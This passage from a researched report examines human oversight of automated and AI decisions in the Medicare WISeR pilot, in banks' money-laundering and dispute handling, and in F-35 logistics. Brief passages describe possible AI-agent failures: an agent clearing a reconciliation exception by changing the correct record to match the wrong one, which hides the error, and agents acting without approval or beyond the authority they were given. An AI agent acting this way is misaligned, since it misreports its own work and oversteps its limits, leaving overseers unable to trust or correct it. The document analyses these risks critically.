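A clinician who overrules a proposed refusal thus turns a $160 gain for her employer into a $20 loss. This could affect her decisions even if the company never tells her to refuse more requests, because it also sets her caseload, decides when the software proposes a refusal, and chooses which clinicians to keep. EFF's account contains no evidence that any company pressured its clinicians, but the payment design gives all six companies a reason to.

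When an appeal succeeds, the company loses its payment but isn't fined, so it ends up where it would have been if the clinician had approved the request at once. A resubmission costs the company slightly more because it has to pay for a second review. Even if every refusal that fails is reversed through resubmission, refusing a doubtful request is still more profitable on average than approving it, as long as more than one refusal in ten stands. A refusal can stand because it was right or because the clinic gave up.

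The quality adjustment applies to a company's other payments too, but it is small. At the full rate, a company earns $1.8 million for 10,000 sound refusals. If it adds 1,200 wrong refusals that nobody overturns, and loses 10 percent of all its payments as a result, it still earns about $1.81 million. CMS's other penalties could cost it much more. The agency says it audits decisions regularly and can withhold payments or expel a company for poor performance. How well these penalties deter wrong refusals depends on how many the auditors find.

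CMS argues that the design discourages wrong refusals. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the clinic resubmits, and has to cover the cost of every resubmission. If clinics keep resubmitting, the company has a good reason to decide correctly the first time. This incentive is weaker for cheap procedures at busy clinics, where resubmitting may cost the clinic more than the procedure earns.

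The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims have no such incentive, because CMS reimburses the cost of their reviews. A private insurer has a stronger one in some respects, because it keeps all the money it saves by refusing care. But if it refuses a treatment that would have helped, it may also have to pay for the patient's later surgery, which a WISeR company doesn't. The doctors who request these services have a financial interest too, because Medicare pays them for each procedure. CMS could remove the reviewers' interest in the outcome by paying the same fee for correct approvals and correct refusals.

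### CMS's letters to four companies

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems with their work. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the replies.

On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes.

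Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent doctors and patients no decision letters on prior authorization requests. CMS also questioned whether Zyter could handle complaints properly. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others and that the problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". But a clinic cannot act on a decision it never receives, even if the review was sound. Zyter said it had been meeting the deadlines since 28 February, the day after CMS's letter.

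CMS's letter to Virtix, dated 17 March, most directly concerns the quality of review. CMS had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters, and wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the pilot's guidance. EFF found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000. EFF does not give the total number of decisions, so the combined refusal rate is unknown.

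Virtix's refusal rate of more than 50 percent is hard to compare directly with Innovaccer's, which was about 20 percent in August, because the companies work in different states and the figures come from different periods. Clinics may have left out more documents in the first months, when the process was new. Independent clinicians would have to decide a random sample of both companies' cases again to find out whether Virtix refused too many or Innovaccer approved too many.

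About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. It planned to approve every request across a whole state until the software was ready. Innovaccer wrote that automatic approval was "the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start. Automatic approvals earn the company nothing, so it had a financial reason to finish the software.

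Innovaccer was also supposed to open an online portal for requests on 5 January. CMS extended the deadline to 5 February, and on 20 February it wrote that Innovaccer had missed the new deadline too. CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments. In September, EFF had said Virtix was the company that had to submit such a plan. CMS may have required one from each company. The released records don't include either company's written reply.

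Automatic approval did not prevent long waits. In feedback forms from March, Ohio doctors' offices described patients in pain who had waited weeks for an answer. One office had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number, without which an approval is of little use. Innovaccer may have started reviewing requests by then, or the requests may have been delayed before the software could approve them. The forms can't show how common such waits were, because offices with a complaint had more reason to reply. The longest wait EFF reports, 83 days, comes from a status report, and EFF does not say which company was responsible.

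### Launch date, software, staffing and review

Most of these failures were not errors of clinical judgement. Better reviewers could not have prevented the problems with Innovaccer's portal or Zyter's letters, for example. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it, although doctors and at least one company had warned that this was too soon.

Staffing also played a part. In August, Innovaccer presented its own figures in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). It had opened its call centre and had expanded and trained its clinical review team in the first half of the year, after the pilot began. Since May, it had logged 45,000 cases, substantially more than it had projected. It received 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails every weekday, and 70 percent of them were about the status of a case.

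Innovaccer had dismissed about 22 percent of the cases, for instance because the service was not part of the pilot, and was waiting for medical records in another 15 percent. It said it approved about 80 percent, which must mean 80 percent of the cases it had decided, since the three figures add up to more than 100 percent. On that reading, it had decided about 28,000 cases and refused about 5,700 of them, or roughly 80 each working day. If each refusal took a clinician 15 minutes, three full-time clinicians could handle them. The actual workload is larger because clinicians must also review every claim for a service that a clinic provided without requesting approval first. The presentation does not separate these claims from requests made in advance.

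Innovaccer reported that it had refined its clinical criteria in response to feedback from doctors' offices. The pilot is not supposed to change Medicare's coverage rules, so Innovaccer presumably changed how it applied them. If so, a reviewer who carefully followed the earlier criteria could still have reached the wrong decision. The company has also stopped accepting medical records by post for claim reviews, although CMS requires companies to be able to offer regular mail as a back-up option.

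The prior approval requirement itself also creates burdens. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval first, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. His clinic then wanted him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt. Even a fast and accurate reviewer might not have saved him the extra trips. Oklahoma's company, Humata, is not one of the four that received a letter.

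The most detailed public figures on delays come from a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals. In April, the hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. They had also hired staff to handle the paperwork. The survey is small, covers only Virtix's state, and comes from hospitals that lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. It also does not separate the company's review time from the time hospitals spent collecting documents and resubmitting requests. In June, The Seattle Times' *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (2026) reported that patients in the state had struggled with delays and denials for months.

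### What the records leave out

EFF's list of the released documents includes the companies' agreements with CMS, the rules for audits and quality scores, and data on the number of requests and the speed of decisions. It mentions no data on how long clinicians spend on each refusal or how often they overrule the AI. Without that data, nobody can tell whether clinicians check the AI's proposals or only sign them.

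The missing times could matter a great deal, because Virtix and the other company could truthfully record that a clinician had reviewed every refusal whether each review took minutes or seconds. If clinicians spent ten minutes on each of the 20,000 refusals, the work took about 3,300 hours, or seven people working full-time for 12 weeks. At the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, all the refusals would have taken less than seven hours.

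How often clinicians overrule the software would not settle the question alone, but CMS could test them by planting valid requests that the software proposes to refuse. EFF also asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias and fabrication. CMS is still releasing records, so it may yet release such tests, along with the results of its audits.

CMS's letters also do not show that anyone lost care they needed. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare patients in the pilot states with similar patients elsewhere. CMS chose the six states partly because such a comparison was feasible, and the released records include contracts for an evaluation.

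Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota published the first study of the pilot in November. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports significant declines in the use of services that WISeR covers. But the researchers could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*.

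Use would fall if reviewers refused procedures, whether or not patients needed them. It would also fall if reviewers refused nothing but the paperwork discouraged doctors from asking or approvals arrived months late. The decline therefore suggests that WISeR reduces spending on these services, but it isn't enough to judge whether its reviewers make good decisions. Researchers could learn more by tracking pain, emergency visits and later surgery among patients who would probably have had the procedures.

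### Congress and the pilot today

On 12 May, GAO concluded that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The health department, which includes CMS, had not submitted the notice and argued that it was only guidance. GAO answered that guidance can also be a rule, and that this notice substantially affected doctors and patients because the new process could change the outcome of their claims. Although the coverage criteria stayed the same, GAO found that the notice in effect transferred authority over certain claims to the companies.

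The decision did not stop the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, called this another sign of lawmakers' concern. The same month, Suzan DelBene, a Democratic representative from Washington state, said older people there should not be "guinea pigs" for an AI experiment, Healthcare Dive reported. CMS maintained that the pilot would curb costly care of limited benefit.

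In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up Democratic Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal WISeR. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The House spending bill then stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

As of early December, WISeR continues in all six states. CMS had planned a 2026 exemption for doctors whose requests nearly always meet the criteria, but it is now due in Ohio in early 2027. The stopgap law expires on 11 December, so opponents could try to block the pilot's funding in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

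The pilot will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress or CMS ends it sooner, and CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services. WISeR currently excludes emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk, but EFF found that a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions. A backlog like Genzeon's could do much more harm to patients waiting for these services than to patients waiting for a back injection.

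## Banks and brokers: supervisory findings, enforcement and case studies

Public-records law let outsiders examine WISeR, but it does not apply to private banks. Most of what outsiders know about banks' exceptions comes from supervisors, enforcement orders and companies that sell software to banks. Enforcement orders describe failures and sellers describe successes, so neither is a good guide to the average bank.

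### Money-laundering alerts

In anti-money-laundering work, as in the earlier suspicious-payment example, the exception is an alert that an analyst has to review. *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024), a U.S. Department of Justice criminal charge, calls the rules that raise these alerts "scenarios". An analyst who finds the activity suspicious escalates it for further investigation or for a report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

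According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts. A transaction can be suspicious because it is unusual for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. Software can flag a $50,000 cash deposit, but an analyst has to find out whether there is a reasonable explanation, such as the customer running a busy restaurant.

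The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulator, has asked many firms how they use AI agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore in January 2026. One type monitors alerts or trading for market manipulation and other prohibited practices. Another carries out routine fraud checks and escalates cases faster. Such agents can fail by not raising an alert when they watch transactions, or by closing the wrong one when they work through alerts. The list does not show how many firms use such agents or how often the agents are wrong.

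### Failed payments and mismatched trades

A payment may fail because the account number does not exist. A trade is mismatched if, for example, the buyer's records show 10,000 shares and the seller's show 1,000. Operations staff work out which record is wrong, contact the other party and correct the error. They have little time, because most US share trades must settle the next business day.

Ruppert's list includes agents that make decisions within set limits and coordinate actions across several systems. Such an agent could fetch two conflicting records, trace the difference to a typing error and propose a correction. In the opinion column *Can AI beat exceptions out of the back office?*, Wong (2026) argues that agents can help with exceptions, but that operations teams need to fix their own processes first. If two of a broker's systems hold different settlement details for the same client,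 an agent can repair each failed trade, but the mismatch will keep causing more failures.

An agent can also clear an exception by changing the correct record to match the wrong one, which hides the error. The number of exceptions cleared is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and someone has to compare a sample of the corrected records with the original orders.

### Lending decisions

When a lender's rules neither approve nor refuse an application, an employee called an underwriter decides it. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Mills (2026) interviewed Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software to banks and insurers. Wehmeyer would leave some decisions to fixed rules, such as a ban on approving businesses in a particular country. He considers agents useful for interpreting information, such as financial data scattered across documents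 or an invoice in another language. Lenders often start the agent on simple applications and let it handle more as it proves accurate.

Wehmeyer warns that a lender can raise its automation rate, the share of cases it handles without a person, while approving more bad loans. He advises lenders to track approval and refusal rates and to look for patterns in staff corrections. He worries most about an agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right". Taktile sells tools for controlling agents, so this warning also helps its business. The interview gives no figures on how many applications agents handle, how many they escalate or how often staff reverse their decisions.

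The measures he recommends can show that something has changed but not why. If the approval rate rises from 60 to 70 percent, the agent may be reading documents better or accepting worse borrowers, and defaults take months or years to appear. The lender can approve a few borderline applicants at random to learn about people it would normally refuse, but it has to accept some losses. Staff corrections are also an incomplete guide, since bank staff in the European lending experiment passed on a model's bias even though they often disagreed with the model.

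### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report published in December 2025, lists several risks of AI agents, which may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or lack the knowledge a specialised task requires. Their many steps can also make a result hard to trace. FINRA reminds brokers that existing rules, including the duty to supervise their business, apply whatever technology they use. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions, but it does not recommend specific answers.

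At that time, brokers used generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information, which does not require an agent. FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of member firms had told the regulator that they used generative AI, double the share a year earlier. This figure covers all generative AI, so the share using agents may be much smaller.

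FINRA now suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access, keep them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, log the agents' activity in detail, and make clear who can shut them down. The OCC and the Financial Stability Board have made similar suggestions about suspending and monitoring agents.

Under FINRA's advice, an agent could collect the history behind an alert, but a person would have to freeze the account. It could trace a mismatched trade but not send the corrected payment. An examiner can check these access rights directly, which is easier than judging how carefully a reviewer read a file. But an agent may be able to close money-laundering alerts without access to any of the three systems, which could let a launderer's transfers continue even if the agent cannot move money.

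The advice is also hard to reconcile with another type of agent on Ruppert's list, which devises trading strategies and executes the trades. FINRA's suggestions are not binding, so a broker could still use such an agent.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, entered plea agreements over its money-laundering controls. The monitoring software in the case applied fixed scenarios and was not an AI agent. FinCEN found that TD had installed it in 2008 with the vendor's off-the-shelf scenarios, without considering whether they suited the bank's products and risks. The system could not monitor 98 percent of domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries wages and bill payments, and it left out most cheques.

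The U.S. Department of Justice put the monitored share at about 8 percent of transaction volume. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion went unmonitored.

Better analysts could not have made up for this gap. Suppose suspicious money was spread evenly across all transactions and the software flagged every suspicious transaction it checked. Analysts who recognised 70 percent of the flagged transactions as suspicious would have found less than 6 percent of the suspicious money, and perfect analysts only 8 percent.

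Bank staff recommended new scenarios, but managers paused changes from late 2016 to 2019 while they upgraded the software. They paused changes again while replacing it, and added no new scenarios for four years.

In 2018, more than 70,000 of the alerts that the software did raise were in a backlog, and analysts handled fewer than 60 percent of alerts within the bank's own time limits. In 2016, the head of the investigations unit had reported that the unit was more than a dozen employees short but had recommended waiting before hiring. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head of anti-money laundering proposed finding ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank's budget policy, known internally as the "flat cost paradigm", was that spending should not rise from year to year.

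One important warning did reach a person with the authority to act. The bank produced a monthly list of its largest cash customers. In 2020, the list included a supposed clothing company in the New York area that handled $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, including during the pandemic. An analyst had highlighted the company, but the officer in charge of compliance responded only by asking for the list quarterly instead of monthly. Da Ying Sze, a man associated with the company, laundered more than $470 million through the bank. Nobody had to record a decision about the names on the list, so the list was easy to ignore.

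FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and found that it had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The OCC (2024) fined it another $450 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond the facts in its plea agreements.

An AI agent might have cleared the 70,000 alerts faster, and managers might have taken the shorter queue as evidence that the controls worked. But the agent would have missed the transactions that never entered the monitoring system. A bank can find such a gap by comparing the total value of each type of payment in its accounts with the total that its monitoring software receives.

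### Apple Card disputes that never reached Goldman Sachs

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card that customers manage on their iPhones, in August 2019. Apple designed the screens, while Goldman lent the money and agreed to investigate disputed charges. Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard that the dispute system was "not fully ready", according to *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, a summary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The companies' contract allowed Apple to seek $25 million in damages for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused.

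The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple describes how customers' disputes went uninvestigated. To dispute a charge, a customer selected it, tapped "Report an Issue", completed a short form and sent a prefilled message. Apple was supposed to pass the dispute to Goldman. In June 2020, Apple added a second form for certain types of dispute, with a message saying that it needed "a little more information". If the customer did not complete this form, Apple did not forward the dispute, and neither company investigated it or contacted the customer again. This had happened to tens of thousands of disputes by the middle of 2021.

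The customer's first message could already count as legal notice of a billing error, which the card issuer must investigate. But Apple's system escalated a complaint only if the customer completed the second form, and otherwise treated it as dropped. Some customers waited a long time for refunds, and Goldman reported some of them to credit agencies over the disputed amounts before anyone had reviewed their complaints.

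Goldman mishandled many other disputes. A card issuer normally has to acknowledge a billing dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. In its order against Goldman, the CFPB (2024) found that the bank sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 resolution letters late or not at all. The bank also held customers liable for tens of thousands of charges that they said were unauthorised, without investigating properly. The CFPB attributed these failures to technology, process and staff errors at Goldman, but did not say how much each contributed. Neither company's case depended on the use of an AI agent.

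The CFPB ordered Apple to pay $25 million. Goldman had to pay a $45 million fine and nearly $20 million to customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*. Apple settled without admitting or denying the findings. It said it strongly disagreed with the CFPB's description and had worked with Goldman to fix "inadvertent issues" quickly, Banking Dive reports. In September 2025, the CFPB (2025) terminated the order against Apple, ending a planned five years of monitoring after less than one year.

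An agent that asks customers for missing documents could cause the same problem if it closes every case where the customer does not reply. Apple and Goldman could have noticed the missing disputes by comparing the number customers sent each day with the number Goldman received. The order required Apple to test any material change to its handling of disputes before introducing it. A test with a few customers who ignored the second form would have exposed the fault.

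### Zafin's study of its own agents

Banks also use agents to change the software their other systems run on. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zafin, a Toronto company that makes pricing software for banks, used agents on its own code. The agents, which ran on Zafin's own AIOS platform, wrote and tested new features but made no decisions about bank customers.

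The researchers selected 49 feature requests from Zafin's backlog. Thirty were for a system that calculates prices across hundreds of millions of accounts, and 19 were for an application that bankers use to negotiate deals. Each agent had its own identity in the staff directory and only the access it needed. People could review the request when it arrived, the agent's plan, and the finished result, and could send the work back at any of these three stages. If an agent found something ambiguous, it could ask a question and pause until someone answered. Riskier work was supposed to get more review, so people may not have checked every request at all three stages.

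| Result | Pricing system | Deal application | All requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Average effort saved (staff estimates) | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Average human interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Median human interventions per request | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average work cycles per request | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Median work cycles per request | 5 | 4 | 5 |

There were about 140 interventions, counting each time a person had to steer, clarify or correct the work. Half of the requests for the deal application took four work cycles or fewer, but the average was 9.4, so a few must have taken far more than the rest. Reviewers who plan their time around a typical request would struggle with these longer ones.

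The savings are estimates from the seller's staff. Developers judged how much effort each job would have taken without AIOS, and team leaders checked their figures. All six authors work for Zafin, and both the platform and the code changed during the two-month study. Daya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group doing the same work without agents, and that they did not measure quality or maintainability. A request that took half the estimated effort would count as a 50 percent saving even if the agent introduced a fault.

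The researchers conclude that Zafin kept control of the work because its logs, access limits and review gates remained in place. But the study does not report how many faults reviewers found or missed, so it cannot show whether those controls worked.

One faulty edit to a money-laundering scenario can affect every later transaction, so reviewing such changes matters. Kang would require a person to approve an agent's approach before it rewrites a screening rule, and to approve the result before release. An agent could change internal logging without either approval. Kang estimates that this graded review would preserve 84 to 97 percent of agents' speed, but the estimate comes from a model, not observed work. Kang also cites research in which review times were 91 percent longer with AI-assisted coding, so some of the time developers save may become extra work for reviewers.

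### Analysts who see only hard cases

A common argument for agents is that they free analysts to concentrate on difficult cases. Suppose ten analysts handle 280 alerts in an eight-hour day. The 240 easy alerts take ten minutes each and the 40 hard ones take an hour each, so each group takes half of the team's time. An agent that closes all the easy alerts would cut the number of alerts by 86 percent but the work by only half.

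With all ten analysts, the bank could now spend two hours on each hard alert. With five, it could spend an hour, as before. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of alerts would keep only two, leaving 24 minutes for each hard alert. Whether agents free analysts or overload them therefore depends heavily on how many analysts the bank keeps.

TD Bank's history makes the worst of these outcomes plausible, because managers there responded to a backlog by looking for ways to investigate less thoroughly. Clearing the backlog then created another. As investigators caught up in early 2019, requests to close accounts rose by 62.5 percent, and until about that summer one person reviewed all the requests for retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. An agent that speeds up the first review could similarly overload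 the people who handle the next step.

Even with enough time for each case, analysts may find a day of only hard cases more tiring than a mixed one. They also no longer regularly see the ordinary transactions that help them recognise unusual ones, and new analysts lose easy cases to learn from. Neither FINRA's 2026 chapter nor the Zafin study measured these effects.

Analysts may also do better with an agent's help. If the agent correctly removes harmless alerts, a larger share of the remaining ones will be suspicious. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, so analysts may miss fewer suspicious alerts. The agent can also help with hard cases by collecting the account history. If that cut each case from 60 minutes to 40, five analysts would have a third of their day to spare, but they would depend on the agent to include the payments that matter.

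Kang lists "governance fatigue" among the threats to human review of agents' code and, like IMDA, proposes tracking review times and corrections to detect it. A bank could also give analysts a random tenth of the easy alerts without revealing that the agent would have closed them. In the example, those 24 alerts would take four hours a day, or half of one analyst's time. Reviewing them would keep the team familiar with ordinary transactions and show how often the agent closes an alert that it should have escalated.

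## Military logistics: audits and programme reports

Military supply organisations, like banks, want software to finish routine cases and leave the difficult ones to people, but they publish even less than banks about how this works. GAO notes that the Defense Department is exempt from the AI inventories that other US agencies must submit, so most of the public record consists of audits, test reports and the agencies' own articles. The best-documented case is the logistics system of the F-35 fighter, which did not involve an AI agent.

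### Supply decisions and how long they stay reversible

A planner can correct a wrong number in a database within seconds, but the parts that depended on it may take years to arrive.

| Decision | Possible error | When people can still undo it | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Too few spare parts planned | Before suppliers need the order | Years of shortage |
| Ordering parts | Wrong part or quantity | Before the supplier ships it | A second wait for the unit |
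| Scheduling maintenance | Inspection set too late | Before the next flight | Failure in use |
| Routing transport | Ship sent into a storm | While another route is open | Days of lost supply |
| Screening suppliers | Fraudulent supplier cleared | Before anyone installs the part | Defective equipment in service |

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the Joint Program Office, which manages the F-35, found that past forecasts of the spare parts the fleet needed were too low. The office now wants about $7.3 billion for additional parts and repair materials by 2031. Money alone may not be enough, because suppliers lack the capacity to meet demand for 48 parts. Some of these, such as the canopy, are among the main reasons aircraft cannot fly missions.

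The share of time that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. Parts shortages were one cause, but Air Force officials also blamed corrosion and new aircraft that arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late.

Officials told GAO that maintainers did not reorder a part until none were left, although they had data that could have helped them predict when to order. GAO's *Military Readiness* describes predictive maintenance, in which staff use sensors and data analysis to schedule work when there is evidence that a machine needs it. If the prediction is too early, staff replace a part that still works, and if it is too late, the part fails in use.

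The two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. An extra pump ties up money and shelf space, while a missing one can keep a truck out of action. Under the threshold formula, a person should therefore review an agent's proposal to cancel an order for a critical part at a much lower risk of error than a proposal to buy one more. This changes when the part is scarce, because an unnecessary order may take it from another unit.

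### AI at the Defense Logistics Agency

According to Nextgov, the Defense Logistics Agency said in March 2025 that it was exploring more than 200 uses of AI and had over 55 models in testing or use. The models described in most detail are predictive. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* (Roberts, 2025) reports that the agency's supplier-risk models had analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000, or 44 percent, as potentially high risk.

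An investigator who spent one hour on each of those vendors would need more than nine years. Staff presumably examine only some of them closely, but Roberts does not explain how they choose. Information from the models prompted an investigation in which a supplier pleaded guilty to providing Turkish-made parts for US weapons while certifying that it had followed American purchasing laws. This conviction shows that the models can point to real fraud, but not how many of the other 19,000 warnings are correct. A false warning can also do harm if it leads the agency to avoid one of the few companies that make a part.

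Another model recommends order quantities for long-term contracts by weighing the risk of buying too much against the discount for a larger order. Both tools are advisory, but a buyer who always accepts the recommended quantity has in effect let the model decide.

The agency also uses AI agents, mainly for work other than supply decisions. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that by March 2026 the agency had deployed them in customer service and information technology. Customers often ask where an order is, and help-desk staff may have to search 24 or 25 systems to find out. The agents let customers get answers without speaking to anyone. A wrong answer could mislead a unit planning a repair, but would not itself move any stock.

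The agency's roughly 10,000 automated contract orders a day are still the clearest example of software acting without a person approving each action. In its public accounts, the agency does not explain which faults send an order to a person, whether there is a price limit, or how often staff change an order before releasing it.

In *The Human-AI Advantage*, a video for the agency, Chada (2026) describes automating "millions of acquisition actions" while people remain at the centre of "every mission-critical decision". Both can be true only if most of those actions are not mission-critical. It is hard to judge from an order alone whether it is mission-critical, since a cheap seal becomes critical when an aircraft cannot fly without it.

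The agency plans to give agents a larger role. In July 2026, it opened an Agency Transformation Center to speed up AI adoption over 18 months. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) quotes the center's director, Major General Stephanie Howard, on the possibility of agents "running in the background to flag things to focus on". Staff would still decide what to do about a flagged shortage, but they might never look at one the agent missed.

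The centre's deputy director also expects early success in using AI to cut steps from complex processes. Some of those steps may be human checks. Before removing a check, the agency would need to know how many errors it catches, so it would need to record what reviewers changed as well as how long they took.

Staff also need to be able to work without the software. Mahoney reports that Roberts raised the problem of adversaries disabling AI tools by attacking network connections. A bank whose agent fails can usually call in more staff or delay some payments, but a supply unit under attack may have to prioritise requests by hand when requests peak, after years of leaving the routine ones to software.

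### 100,000 agents in two weeks

The rest of the Defense Department has adopted agents faster. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that staff built 100,000 agents in about two weeks on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. By April, the platform had more than 1.2 million users. The figures cover the whole department, and the article does not say how many agents work on logistics or whether any can act in other systems.

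If testing each agent took one person one working day, testing 100,000 of them would take 400 people a year. Many agents probably only summarise or draft documents and need much less testing. But the department would have to know what each agent can do before deciding which to test first.

Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, said that the department had lost some very good people and that the remaining staff were "pressurized" to use the technology. As an example of its benefits, he described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and itself judged the result its best in five years. He also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains.

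### The F-35's missing logbooks

Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main contractor, developed the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to manage the aircraft's parts, maintenance, training and mission planning. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), development began in 2002. The version with everything needed to complete developmental testing was ready in September 2018, nearly eight years late.

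Much of the trouble with ALIS came from a fixed rule that it had to contain complete electronic logbooks for certain parts of an aircraft before each flight. A logbook records a part's history and how many more hours it can fly. If one was missing or wrong, ALIS signalled that the squadron should ground the aircraft, even when maintainers knew that the part was safe and correctly installed.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019) found that many parts arrived without a usable logbook.

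| Base | Period | Parts delivered | Parts without a usable logbook |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hill | 17–30 September 2018 | 74 | 59 (80%) |
| Luke | June 2018 | 263 | 213 (81%) |
| Beaufort | September 2017 | 132 | 58 (44%) |

These three samples cannot establish a rate for the whole fleet, but programme officials told the auditors that over half of all F-35s were flying with such parts on any given day. Lockheed sometimes failed to create or send a logbook, or entered incorrect data. Military staff caused other gaps by not following procedures when they installed, removed or transferred parts.

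Staff were supposed to set the part aside and follow a seven-step process. If that failed, they sent Lockheed a request, and the company charged the government for it. They sent more than 15,000 requests between December 2015 and June 2018. An answer could take months. In the year to September 2019, one site lost 9,262 hours, or 9 percent of possible flight hours, to unresolved requests about ALIS.

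Commanders at Luke (in August 2017) and Hill (in February 2018) sped up the process by naming staff who could use their professional judgement to declare an aircraft safe despite a missing logbook. The Joint Program Office's instruction prohibited installing parts with missing logbooks, but in October 2018 the office issued a memo allowing what the two bases were already doing.

### Records kept by hand

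Overriding the rule created more work, because someone had to count the hours that ALIS could not. Staff at Luke used a spreadsheet or a whiteboard. In July 2018, they used the whiteboard to track a pilot's seat survival kit, which the auditors classed as a critical safety part.

GAO found staff keeping separate records at all five bases it visited. One base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half to five full-time employees. Another had 20 people following up ALIS problems full-time.

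The Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors contractors for the Pentagon, estimated that missing logbooks had cost up to $303 million in military labour since 2015. It multiplied the number of reported problems by an average labour cost per problem. At $11,000, the top of the agency's range for that cost, $303 million implies about 27,500 problems. A narrower estimate, covering 27 people reassigned at three bases, was just over $1.3 million. The larger figure also includes work by people who kept their usual jobs, but the true cost is uncertain.

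Maintainers could use professional judgement to correct some of the false alarms, for example by checking whether a wheel was correctly fitted. Others required information that nobody at the base had, such as how many hours a used part had flown before it was installed. Maintainers tracking parts on a whiteboard could record only the hours flown after installation. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that mistakes in manual tracking could endanger aircrews. The people correcting the system might themselves make a wrong entry that keeps a part in use after its safe life has ended.

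Frequent false alarms also make real ones easier to miss. During six months of 2019, one base had up to 400 record problems in a week, and its squadrons commonly flew aircraft with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. Staff told GAO that they might ignore an alert about a real fault. If two of 400 alerts were real, a team that overrode them all would be right 99.5 percent of the time but miss both real faults. Neither audit reports how many of the actual overrides were wrong.

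The maintainers' work also made Lockheed's performance look better. On 16 July 2018, 20 of the 22 aircraft in one unit at Luke had parts with incomplete records, 172 problems in all. The base reported all 20 aircraft as available because maintainers had installed the parts anyway, and Lockheed's bonus payments depended partly on availability. The Joint Program Office had not told its representatives at the bases to report either the missing logbooks or the manual work. One representative told the auditors he did not know about the contract he was supposed to oversee, though he later said he had misspoken.

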